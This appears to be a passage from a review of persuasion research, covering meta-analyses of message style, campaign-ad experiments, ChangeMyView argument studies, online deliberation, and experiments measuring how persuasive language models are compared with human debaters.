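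| Intense or mild language | 15 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 | 43% |
| Statistical or narrative evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 | 40% |
| Narrative or non-narrative message | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 | 22% |
| Strong or weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 | 35% |
| Vivid or pallid | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 | 17% |
| More or less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 | 1% |

Intense language, threats and vividness are the three most emotive choices here, and any of the three might backfire in a new case. The interval is widest for threats. On a 0–100 scale, the more frightening message could be anywhere from 17 points less persuasive to 26 points more persuasive than the milder one.

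Only two of the 30 prediction intervals stay above zero. One is for disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique in which the seller says something odd, such as giving the price in pennies, and then calls the offer a bargain. The other is for the amount of evidence in a message, and comes from Stiff's reviews. The 30 choices did not include length, so the evidence result is the closest available, and it favours saying more. However, the studies behind it are at least forty years old, and a longer message does not necessarily contain more evidence.

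These intervals are also uncertain. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues point out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of new cases only on average over many meta-analyses. A single interval may cover more or fewer, especially if it is based on few studies, as the one for intense language is.

### Whether specifying conditions helps

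O'Keefe and Hoeken also tested whether a style works under the right conditions (moderators), as persuasion researchers often suggest when average effects are small. They calculated separate averages for 93 single conditions, such as print messages, and for 214 pairs of conditions. The prediction interval included both gains and losses for 97% of the single conditions and 99% of the pairs. In print, for example, narratives had a small average advantage (*r* = 0.055), but the interval extended to −0.127.

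Picking the most favourable condition for each choice raised the average by only about 0.06, and picking the most favourable pair raised it by 0.07. That is like an advantage growing from 4 points to 6 or 7.

Conditions may still matter. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine single conditions, and only nine had enough for pairs. Half of the results for pairs concern one choice, whether to describe an identifiable victim. Reviewers could examine only the conditions that the original studies reported, which tend to be basic facts about the message and the audience. O'Keefe and Hoeken accept that subtler conditions, or combinations of four or six, might produce larger and more consistent effects. But a writer who knows little about the readers would find a rule with six conditions hard to follow.

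One likely reason for the inconsistency is that two texts in the same style can have little else in common. For *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (2022), Blumenau and Lauderdale wrote 336 arguments, using 14 kinds of rhetoric on each side of 12 British policy issues, and asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. On average, appeals to authority did well, while personal attacks and arguments built on metaphor and imagery did worst. But persuasiveness varied much more among arguments of the same kind than between the averages for each kind, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments.

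Blumenau and Lauderdale then measured how much each argument changed attitudes in a second group of people, and the first group's choices strongly predicted the size of those changes.

### An archive of campaign advertisements

Political campaigns have tested far more messages than most academics can afford to. In 2018 and 2020, 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns hired the company Swayable to test their video advertisements. Participants watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as a warning about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 experiments on persuading people to support or oppose a candidate, which covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 participants. Because the archive is complete,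 disappointing results could not have been left out.

The table shows shifts in vote choice on a 0–100 scale. "Weaker" and "stronger" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, after removing the variation due to chance.

| Elections | Average advertisement | Standard deviation of true effects | Weaker advertisement | Stronger advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 3.69 |
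| 2020, offices below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 1.65 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.19 |

All of these effects are small, but a stronger advertisement persuaded more than four times as much as a weaker one in 2018 and more than twice as much in 2020. If the true effects follow a bell curve, only about 5% of the 2018 advertisements and under 1% of the 2020 ones would have reduced support for their candidate.

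Research assistants rated the advertisements on features that academics or campaigners expected to matter, including anger, enthusiasm, negative tone, testimonials and new facts. Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether each feature predicted success in every set of elections where they had measured it. Only one of 39 tests gave a consistent result, and neither anger nor enthusiasm was consistently related to success. The exception was that "pushier" advertisements, which told viewers more aggressively what to think or do, made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 elections. These advertisements did not consistently affect vote choice, however, and the raters often disagreed about which ones were pushy.

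Within one set of elections, the main features together accounted for up to about a third of the variation in how much advertisements affected vote choice, but a campaign couldn't have used the pattern from 2018 to choose its advertisements for 2020. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that voters interpret each advertisement in light of current events and the other messages they have seen. For instance, praising a candidate's experience may work better after an opponent has attacked it.

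The campaigns chose which advertisements to make angry, so the archive can't show how adding anger would change a particular advertisement's effect. It also contains no essays, so it can't show how length affects persuasion.

Professional experience doesn't seem to make up for the lack of a rule about which messages persuade. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals did no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues.

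### Whether averages hide large effects on some readers

An emotive message with a small average effect might still be very persuasive to some audiences.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of a message's style depends slightly on the reader's personality. In four studies, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the style matched their personality. The researchers call the effects "rather small" and estimate that a perfect match instead of a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. However, they counted anyone who rated the advertisement above the middle of the scale as persuaded, whether or not that person's opinion changed. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that such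 advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

Large effects hidden by a small average are harder to find. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements on 34,000 Americans in 59 experiments between March and November 2016 (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*). The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and attacks worked about as well as positive advertisements.

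Coppock and colleagues also show how a belief in large hidden effects could arise by chance. If journals had published only the team's statistically significant results on how favourably people viewed the candidates, readers would have seen one large success and three failures. Theorists could then have attributed the difference to the content of the advertisements or the stage of the campaign, even though the full set of results varied no more than chance would predict.

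The experiments can't rule out moderate differences between audiences. The estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans in the effect on vote choice has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, almost three times the average effect. The much larger Swayable archive did show real variation between advertisements. Effects there were somewhat larger on independents than on partisans, but the features that predicted success were inconsistent even within each group.

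More elaborate matching hasn't helped much either. According to MIT News, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found that matching advertisements to several of a person's characteristics worked no better than matching them to one. Personalised AI messages did not clearly outperform generic ones in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* or *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In *What's at stake in political messaging?*, Hewitt (2022) found that the group differences predicted by moral reframing appeared on some issues but not others.

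### What a general rule would need

The claim that short, emotive messages persuade more is a prediction about messages that people have yet to write. Supporting it would require a prediction interval that stays above zero, and nobody seems to have one for messages that are both short and emotive. Favorable average effects for each feature alone wouldn't be enough, because O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the effects of such features add up. The opposite claim, that long, nuanced messages persuade more, has the same problem.

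An angry post that changed more minds than a careful essay is one case out of a wide range of results. O'Keefe and Hoeken advise choosing the version that does better on average, without expecting it to do better every time or by much. Testing the actual texts would be more reliable but expensive. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assume for campaigns, detecting a 1-point difference between two versions would take roughly 12,600 readers and cost $31,500.

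## Whether people change their minds in online debate

Online debate is a cheaper source of evidence than paying 12,600 readers to compare two versions of a text, which few writers can afford. Much of the research on online debate uses Reddit's ChangeMyView.

### How the forum works

A user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. As Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát explain in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, posters must hold the view themselves, give their reasons in at least 500 characters, be open to changing their mind, and be willing to discuss it within three hours of posting. Direct replies must question some part of the view and contribute something meaningful, without being rude or hostile. Moderators enforce these rules.

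When a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster answers it with a delta (∆, a symbol for change) and explains what changed. A program confirms the deltas and keeps a public ranking of the people who have earned the most.

Malone (2017), a reporter for NPR, describes Liz Weeks, who thought a gift should be judged only by how much it benefits the recipient. Other users found this cold, but 35 pages of discussion did not change her mind. Then someone accepted her point about the purpose of gifts but argued that cash doesn't always serve it, because people don't always know the best thing to buy themselves. Weeks called this "a very good point" and awarded a delta. She seems to have changed her mind about cash but not about what gifts are for.

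### How often anyone awards a delta

Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected more than 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Among those with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, about 70% ended without a delta. Ta et al. instead counted individual replies, and found that 99.39% of the roughly 740,000 direct replies to posts up to October 2018 earned no delta.

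*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) analysed 5.8 million replies, including replies to other replies. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues) studied about 40,000 posts on social and political subjects.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share with a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Petruzzellis and colleagues | Posts on social and political subjects | 47% |
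| Tan and colleagues | Active discussions | About 30% |
| Na and DeDeo | Replies at every level | About 1% |
| Ta et al. | Direct replies to the post | 0.61% |

The figures for whole discussions are much higher because each poster hears from many people. If a post gets 50 direct replies, and each has an independent 0.61% chance of earning a delta, the chance that at least one earns one is 1 − 0.9939⁵⁰, or about 26%. The gap between 30% and 47% is harder to explain, but the two collections cover different years and the researchers selected the posts differently.

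A poster on this forum fairly often changes their mind, but any one reply very rarely gets the credit. The 99% of replies that get no delta aren't necessarily unpersuasive, because the poster may not read them all, or may give a single delta for a point that several people made. Written arguments succeeded far more often in the experiment by Naunov and colleagues, but that experiment counted a move from 8 to 7 on the opinion scale as success, and a poster might not think such a small change worth announcing publicly.

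Success also depends on the subject. Na and DeDeo found that 1.35% of replies containing words typical of arguments earned a delta. The rate was 1.04% in discussions of race and culture, 1.19% for morality and 1.70% for food and animals. These differences fit the research on moral conviction, although replies about morality still earned a delta about 70% as often as replies about food and animals.

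It is hard to tell in advance which posters will change their minds. Tan and colleagues found that posters who wrote "I" were more persuadable than those who wrote "we", and that those who wrote calmly were more persuadable than those who wrote excitedly. But human judges shown two posts did no better than chance at guessing which author had changed their mind, and a computer program would choose correctly between such a pair only 54% of the time.

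### Two similar replies to the same person

To find out which replies succeed, Tan and colleagues compared challengers who argued with the same poster about the same opinion. For each challenger who won a delta, they found the unsuccessful challenger in that discussion whose opening reply was most similar in wording. They measured similarity as the number of distinct words the two replies shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, ignoring very common words such as "the". Two replies with 60 distinct words each, 20 of them shared, would have a similarity of 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2.

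One pair of replies answered a driver who wanted people to be free to choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. The first challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame for an accident. The second won the delta with a longer reply that asked the driver to imagine doing 65 miles an hour and suddenly catching up with someone doing 40.

In a test on 807 pairs, choosing the longer text picked the winner 60% of the time for opening replies and 66% of the time for everything the challenger wrote in the exchange, compared with 50% for guessing. The 66% is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because posters are more likely to answer arguments they find interesting, which gives the challenger a reason to write more.

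Successful replies also had more links, hedges and examples, and were more often divided into paragraphs and bullet points. They used calmer words, according to a dictionary that rates how exciting words are ("librarian" is rated as calm and "terrorism" as exciting). Successful replies shared less vocabulary with the poster, apart from common words such as "the" and "but". Measures of this overlap predicted which reply would succeed better than length did, with 65% accuracy for opening replies. Replies that use different words probably do better because they raise different considerations. A person who complains about what a congestion charge costs drivers has already thought about cost, but perhaps not about asthma or bus times.

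### Cutting replies to the same length

Longer replies tend to have more of almost everything, including links and hedges, so these features might predict success only because length does. Tan and colleagues checked this by cutting the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Suppose a 300-word reply with six hedges persuaded someone and a 150-word reply with three hedges failed. Cutting the first reply to 150 words would probably leave it with about three hedges, so the two replies would no longer differ in hedging.

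After the cut, links, calmer words and a vocabulary different from the poster's were still associated with success, but the number of hedges was not. This is consistent with Ta et al., who measured hedges as a percentage of words and did not find them among the most important features. Together, these results strengthen the suspicion that length explains Quensel and colleagues' small positive result for hedges.

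However, the test can hide real effects. It compares a whole short reply with only the beginning of a long one, and a writer may save the hedges or the best argument for the end. Tan and colleagues warn that a feature may still matter even if it stops predicting success once the long reply is cut. The test was also designed to remove the effect of length, so it can't show whether length itself persuades.

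### Early replies and long exchanges

Challengers who join a discussion early are much more likely to change the poster's mind. Among posts with at least ten challengers, the first two challengers were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Tan and colleagues also found this early advantage among first-time participants, so experienced users' spotting new posts sooner does not fully explain it. A late challenger may fail with a good argument because someone else has already made it.

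Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often, but only up to a point. Those who replied five times in the same exchange succeeded in about 1 case in 3,000, and none of the 129 who replied six times or more succeeded. This doesn't prove that persistence puts people off, because a poster who is easily persuaded awards a delta early and the exchange ends, so the posters still arguing after five rounds are mostly those the argument has failed to move.

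Posters who heard from more challengers were more likely to change their minds, although each extra challenger added less than the one before. Several people pursuing the same line of argument were less persuasive than one person who wrote the same number of replies. So having more challengers may help mainly because they bring more arguments.

### Length, complexity and emotional words

Ta et al. compared all 4,515 direct replies that won a delta with 4,505 replies from the same posts that did not. They started with features that earlier research had linked to persuasion and used a statistical procedure to keep the five that best predicted a delta. The table shows how the odds of a delta change when one feature rises by one unit (presumably one standard deviation) and the other four stay the same.

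| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 1.23 |
| Reading difficulty | 1.10 |
| Analytic wording | 1.10 |
| References to oneself ("I", "my") | 0.92 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.54 |

For an ordinary direct reply, an odds ratio of 1.23 would raise the chance of a delta from 0.61% to about 0.75%.

The largest effect in the table, that of low word variety, probably reflects length. Ta et al. measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This figure falls as a text grows, because every writer has to reuse words such as "the" and "of". Ta et al. suggest that repetition makes an argument easier to follow, but when Tan and colleagues cut the replies in each pair to the same length, the successful ones had the more varied vocabulary. If low variety partly reflects length, the ratio of 1.23 for the number of words understates how strongly length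 is associated with success.

Emotional words were associated with slightly less success. In a separate analysis, Ta et al. combined related features into broader scores. A one-unit rise in the negative emotion score was associated with 11% lower odds of a delta, and a one-unit rise in the positive emotion score with 8% lower odds. These scores are rough, since the positive one also counts hedges. Still, neither these results nor the finding on calmer words supports the idea that heated language wins more arguments on this forum.

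### Which kinds of argument succeed

Na and DeDeo used a program to sort about 1,500 words and phrases into six groups, based on which ones tend to occur together in arguments. They then checked how often replies dominated by each group earned a delta.

| Kind of argument | Typical phrases | Chance of a delta compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and examples | "mainly because", "directly correlated" | +23.0% |
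| Personal experience | "seemed like", "never felt" | +19.7% |
| Probability | "more likely", "average person" | +15.4% |
| Definitions | "defined as", "distinction between" | −18.5% |
| Relevance | "completely irrelevant", "never said" | −19.4% |
| Proof and certainty | "can't prove", "objectively true" | −20.2% |

On average, 1.35% of replies earned a delta, so these figures mean a rate of about 1.7% for replies about causes and examples and 1.1% for those about proof and certainty. The less successful kinds are mostly criticisms of the poster's reasoning or use of a word, while the more successful ones are claims about the world.

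The result for personal experience seems to contradict Ta et al., who conclude that less anecdotal messages do better, but neither study measured anecdotes directly. Ta et al. counted words such as "I", which also appear in "I think you're wrong". Na and DeDeo included "definitely agree" in the personal group, so some of those replies may have succeeded by agreeing with part of the post. Research that looks more closely at the narrative features of replies has also produced conflicting results.

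Na and DeDeo also found that, among users with at least twenty comments, the most reliably successful favoured impersonal, concrete arguments. They did 32% better than average, while users who favoured personal, abstract arguments did 28% worse. Replying personally may therefore work well in a single comment without being the best habit for someone who argues often.

Upvotes are a poor guide to which arguments change minds. On ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to comments that change their view, arguments from probability won more deltas than average but no more upvotes. On LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear reasoning, these arguments scored below average and personal comments scored highest. LessWrong has no deltas, so it is unknown whether personal comments changed more minds there.

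### The most successful persuaders

*Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* (Papakonstantinou and Horne, 2023) compared the forum's top-ranked users with equally active users who persuaded fewer people. The top persuaders wrote longer comments, cited outside evidence more often, used more moral reasoning and less informal language, and had more back-and-forth with other users. The short conference abstract gives no figures for the size of these differences.

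They also report that top persuaders tended to share some content with the poster, whereas Tan and colleagues found that successful replies used different words from the poster's. The two results are compatible if good persuaders stay on the poster's subject and say something new about it. But the study of top persuaders compared people, while Tan and colleagues compared similar replies in the same discussion.

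Because the two groups were equally active, practice alone can't explain why the top persuaders did better. Practice may not help much anyway. Tan and colleagues found that people who argued often had higher success rates, but their rates did not rise over time. They may have been better from the start, or they may have improved while taking on opinions that were harder to change.

### Conceding a point and attacking an argument

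The person who finally persuaded Liz Weeks began by accepting one of her premises. *Change my view* suggests this is a good approach in general. The researchers used language models to identify which of ten strategies each reply used, then tested which strategies predicted a delta. In the table, a positive coefficient means the strategy was associated with more deltas, and a negative one means it was associated with fewer.

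| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

The result for concession resembles Xu and Petty's finding that people with strong views become more open when a writer acknowledges those views. But the persuasion could also come first, since a challenger who sees the poster giving ground may concede points in return. Anyone replying on this forum also has to dispute part of the poster's view, so a reply that concedes a point normally includes an argument too. The result therefore doesn't show that conceding works without one.

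Some of the labels are too broad to be very informative. "Emotional appeals and manipulation" includes personal attacks and rhetorical questions as well as emotional language, so the effects of a moving appeal and an insult could cancel out. The small negative figure for logic and evidence is surprising, because *Change my view* took its replies from Tan and colleagues' data, in which links were associated with success. The paper says that the label may cover replies that mention evidence but don't use it well. It also split evidence between two categories by counting the citing of sources as establishing credibility.

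According to Petruzzellis and colleagues, Priniski and Horne found in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View* (2018) that factual evidence helped to change minds in general but not on social and moral issues, even though people offered more of it there. Figures about a congestion charge might therefore persuade someone who doubts that it reduces traffic, but not someone who thinks it unfair.

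### What the forum leaves out

These studies mostly compare longer and shorter civil arguments, so they barely test the suspicion that short, heated messages change more minds, even though their results seem to contradict it. The forum's rules forbid hostile replies and replies with little substance, and Tan and colleagues dropped pairs in which an opening reply had fewer than 50 words.

The posters are also unusual because they have written out their reasons, admitted that they may be wrong and asked strangers to correct them. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, they are motivated to think about what they read, so they should respond to the content of the arguments. Ta et al. add that Reddit users tend to be young and male. People who come across a political post while scrolling might respond very differently.

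Similar figures for less willing audiences are hard to find. Twitter and Facebook don't ask users to mark the message that changed their mind. Tan and colleagues point out that Debate.org and other debate sites lack ChangeMyView's combination of posters who are open to persuasion, many attempts to persuade the same person, and a record of which attempt worked.

Even for willing readers, data from the forum can't show that lengthening a reply would make it more persuasive, because people who write longer replies may know more about the subject. Ta et al. accounted for some people being more successful than others in general, but the same person may write 400 words about a subject they know and 80 about one they don't. Posters might also award a delta partly to thank someone for an obvious effort, which the forum's culture encourages.

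Ta et al. sampled only posts where at least one reply had changed the poster's mind. Their data can therefore show which reply is likely to persuade a poster who changes their mind, but not whether longer replies would have persuaded the posters who never did.

Crediting a single reply with a change of view is also questionable. If three short replies weaken an opinion and a fourth, longer one changes it, the fourth gets the delta. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020), in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes*, treated a change of view as the cumulative result of a discussion. Their model, which accounted for the order of the comments, predicted changes of view notably better than models that did not.

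### What happens after a delta

A delta can mean that someone has abandoned an opinion, qualified it or merely accepted that the other side has a good point. The forum doesn't distinguish between these or record whether the change lasts.

Petruzzellis and colleagues looked for effects on behaviour. They followed about 29,000 people who had posted social or political opinions on ChangeMyView, roughly half of whom had awarded a delta. They checked which of 51 political and social Reddit forums these people commented in during the year before and the year after. If deltas marked deep changes of outlook, people who gave them should have joined and left more of these forums than those who didn't.

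Overall, they did not. People who awarded a delta were more likely to join or leave only seven of the 51 forums, and most of those seven publish satire and memes. One was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which people were about 20% more likely to leave after awarding a delta. They were more likely both to join and to leave the other six, so the changes had no consistent political direction. Posting on ChangeMyView at all was more strongly linked to changing forums than awarding a delta was. Its users had about 50% higher odds of changing which forums they took part in than similar people who posted on AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, perhaps because people who post on ChangeMyView are already reconsidering their opinions.

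The test is demanding, because a socialist who changes their mind about rent control has no reason to leave a forum for socialists. The study therefore fits the view that most deltas mark limited changes, but it can't show that those changes were insincere or soon faded.

### Group deliberation online

Organised discussions can reach people who have not asked to have their views challenged. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed three large events at which participants read balanced briefing material, discussed policy proposals in small video groups and put questions to experts. Polling firms recruited the participants, who were paid. An automated moderator limited each turn to 45 seconds, enough for about 110 words.

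Two of the events, on the governance of virtual worlds and of AI, had control groups that answered the same surveys without deliberating. The researchers wanted to know whether people had reconsidered their opinions individually or had all shifted together. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of participants and asks whether the person who agreed more with a proposal before the event still agreed more afterwards:

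τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before the event and 4, 3 and 9 after it, the first two people switch order and the other two pairs keep theirs, so τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. If no pair switches order, τ is 1, even if everyone's rating has changed.

At the larger event, with 6,342 participants from 32 countries, the median τ across 71 questions was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for the control group. On 69 of the questions, τ was lower for those who deliberated, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. A τ of 0.296 means about 35% of pairs changed places in the control group, where nobody had tried to persuade anyone, and deliberation raised this to about 38%. Most of the reshuffling came from people answering the same question differently on two occasions, which is a good reason to distrust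 any study of changed minds that has no control group.

People's opinions sometimes became more spread out after deliberation. At the larger event, this happened on 39% of the questions among those who deliberated, compared with 3% in the control group.

The third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities, had no control group, but the researchers could link what people said to how opinions changed. A language model rated 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average rating was one point higher, its members' opinions moved 1.60 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale, after adjusting for their initial opinions and the topic. So a group whose statements averaged 1.5 would move about 0.8 points further than a neutral group, equivalent to 8 points on a 0–100 scale.

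People may have spoken in favour of a proposal *because* the briefing had already persuaded them. To reduce this problem, Goyal and colleagues looked separately at members who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of each group. These members' opinions moved by 1.19 points for each extra point of support. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, this is fairly good evidence that listening to others changed some opinions, although silent members might have been following the majority rather than its reasons.

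Expressed support predicted a larger shift in groups that gave more justification for what they said, but not in groups that introduced more new ideas. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people respond to well-reasoned arguments. However, the language model scored a statement's justification by whether it included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A student who described living on the minimum wage would have scored well without making any general argument, so the result is at least as much evidence that concrete examples persuade people as that careful reasoning does. A speaker could give either an example or a reasoned argument in 45 seconds.

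## Experiments with AI persuaders on the amount of information

Everyone in those discussion groups chose what to say, as people do on ChangeMyView, so researchers could only compare speakers who gave many reasons with speakers who gave few. Language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a cleaner test because they will argue for almost any position in whatever style researchers request. Researchers can assign a style at random to each of thousands of conversations, then count what each conversation contained. Because the same model uses every style, differences in skill between persuaders can't explain the results, although a model may be better at some styles than others.

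In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) gave 4,829 Americans short messages on subjects such as gun control and a carbon tax. Messages by two early models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, moved readers by 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale, about as much as messages by members of the public, although readers noticed a difference in style. Nearly all of them assumed that a person had written the AI messages, but they considered that person better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the actual human writers.

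### Eight instructions for the same persuader

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

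Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to give plenty of facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that other people agreed, or draw out the person's views before arguing, as deep canvassers do. Another described the techniques of parliamentary debate, and the last let the model choose among all of these.

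AI persuaders told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those given the basic instruction. The next best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points, so storytelling added at most that much. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

This is strong evidence that information persuades more than these alternatives when a chatbot uses them, but weaker evidence about human persuaders. A canvasser can describe an immigrant they know, while a model has no experiences to share. A model that uses several of its turns to ask questions also has fewer left for arguments. Most of the 707 issues were ordinary policy questions, whereas deep canvassers have mainly worked on attitudes towards immigrants and transgender people.

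Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than its message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these gains as 41% and 52%, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points. A text that takes less than a minute to read had about two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The conversation contained more words and more claims, and it let the model reply to each person's objections, so the comparison can't show which of these produced the difference.

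### Counting claims

To find out why information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. A language model counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.87). Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, or about 3 points for every ten claims.

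The slope is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.38, but the correlation between claims and persuasion has a best estimate of 0.76 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. So persuasion clearly rose with the number of claims on average, but the number of claims might account for nearly all of the difference in persuasion between instructions or almost none of it.

The researchers also randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and a model told to give evidence may organise its case better or spend less time on pleasantries. One of their results suggests that something besides quantity matters. They trained a program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade most, and had some models send the reply it picked. For the open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the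 extra claims would explain about 0.3 of those 2.3 points.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) could not reproduce the overall advantage of information. They gave four models either the same information instruction or a plain instruction to persuade. In their first experiment, with 12,988 Americans, the models argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. The table shows how many more people took the model's side than in the control group, in percentage points.

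| Comparison | Information instruction | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, all models | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Minimum wage, all models | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1, both issues | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| The other three models, both issues | 15.6 to 19.2 | 14.8 to 18.5 |

The instruction made little difference to three of the models and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Across this experiment and a second one with newer models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. Recent models may already use many facts when told only to persuade, so the instruction would add little, but that doesn't explain why it made GPT less persuasive.

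Chen and colleagues also showed some participants a 30- to 60-second video on immigration by a human advocate. The video persuaded 13.5% of viewers, compared with 20.3% for the chatbots. Again, the short message had about two-thirds the effect of the long conversation, although the two also differed in medium and content.

### Holding AI to human length and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) limited how much a model could write. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and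 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and the tournament's best performers by 7.2. The debaters did better, but AI was more persuasive than any of these groups. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the same round, some participants talked to an AI that the researchers had limited to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed.

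| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Shift (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, so it only tied with the coached debaters. This is the most direct evidence that writing more can persuade more. Both versions of the AI had about six and a half exchanges per conversation, so the unlimited one wrote about 1,900 words and the limited one about 350. Cutting more than four-fifths of the words removed only about 30% of the effect, which shows diminishing returns.

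Because the researchers limited length and speed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People who wait a minute and a half for every reply may get bored or use the time to think of objections. Participants' ratings of their partner suggest that the loss of content mattered most. With the limits on the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell less, by 6 or 7 points.

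The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion and predicted it better than the number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each additional claim may add a little persuasion, a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a given person, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The last is the peripheral cue that Petty and Cacioppo described. All three are hard to reconcile with the idea that weak arguments dilute strong ones, unless participants found most of the claims reasonably strong.

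The tie with the coached debaters does not fit well with the simplest version of this account. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, implying a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The limited AI made 12. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, was associated with 4.2 more points, so at the same proportional rate, going from 4.6 to 12 should have added about 3.5. The actual difference was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. The debaters may have made up for having fewer facts by choosing better ones or by reading their partners well.

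Human persuaders also reported how they had argued. In 71% of their conversations, they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

Unlike many studies of style, this one offers encouraging evidence about opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the unlimited AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

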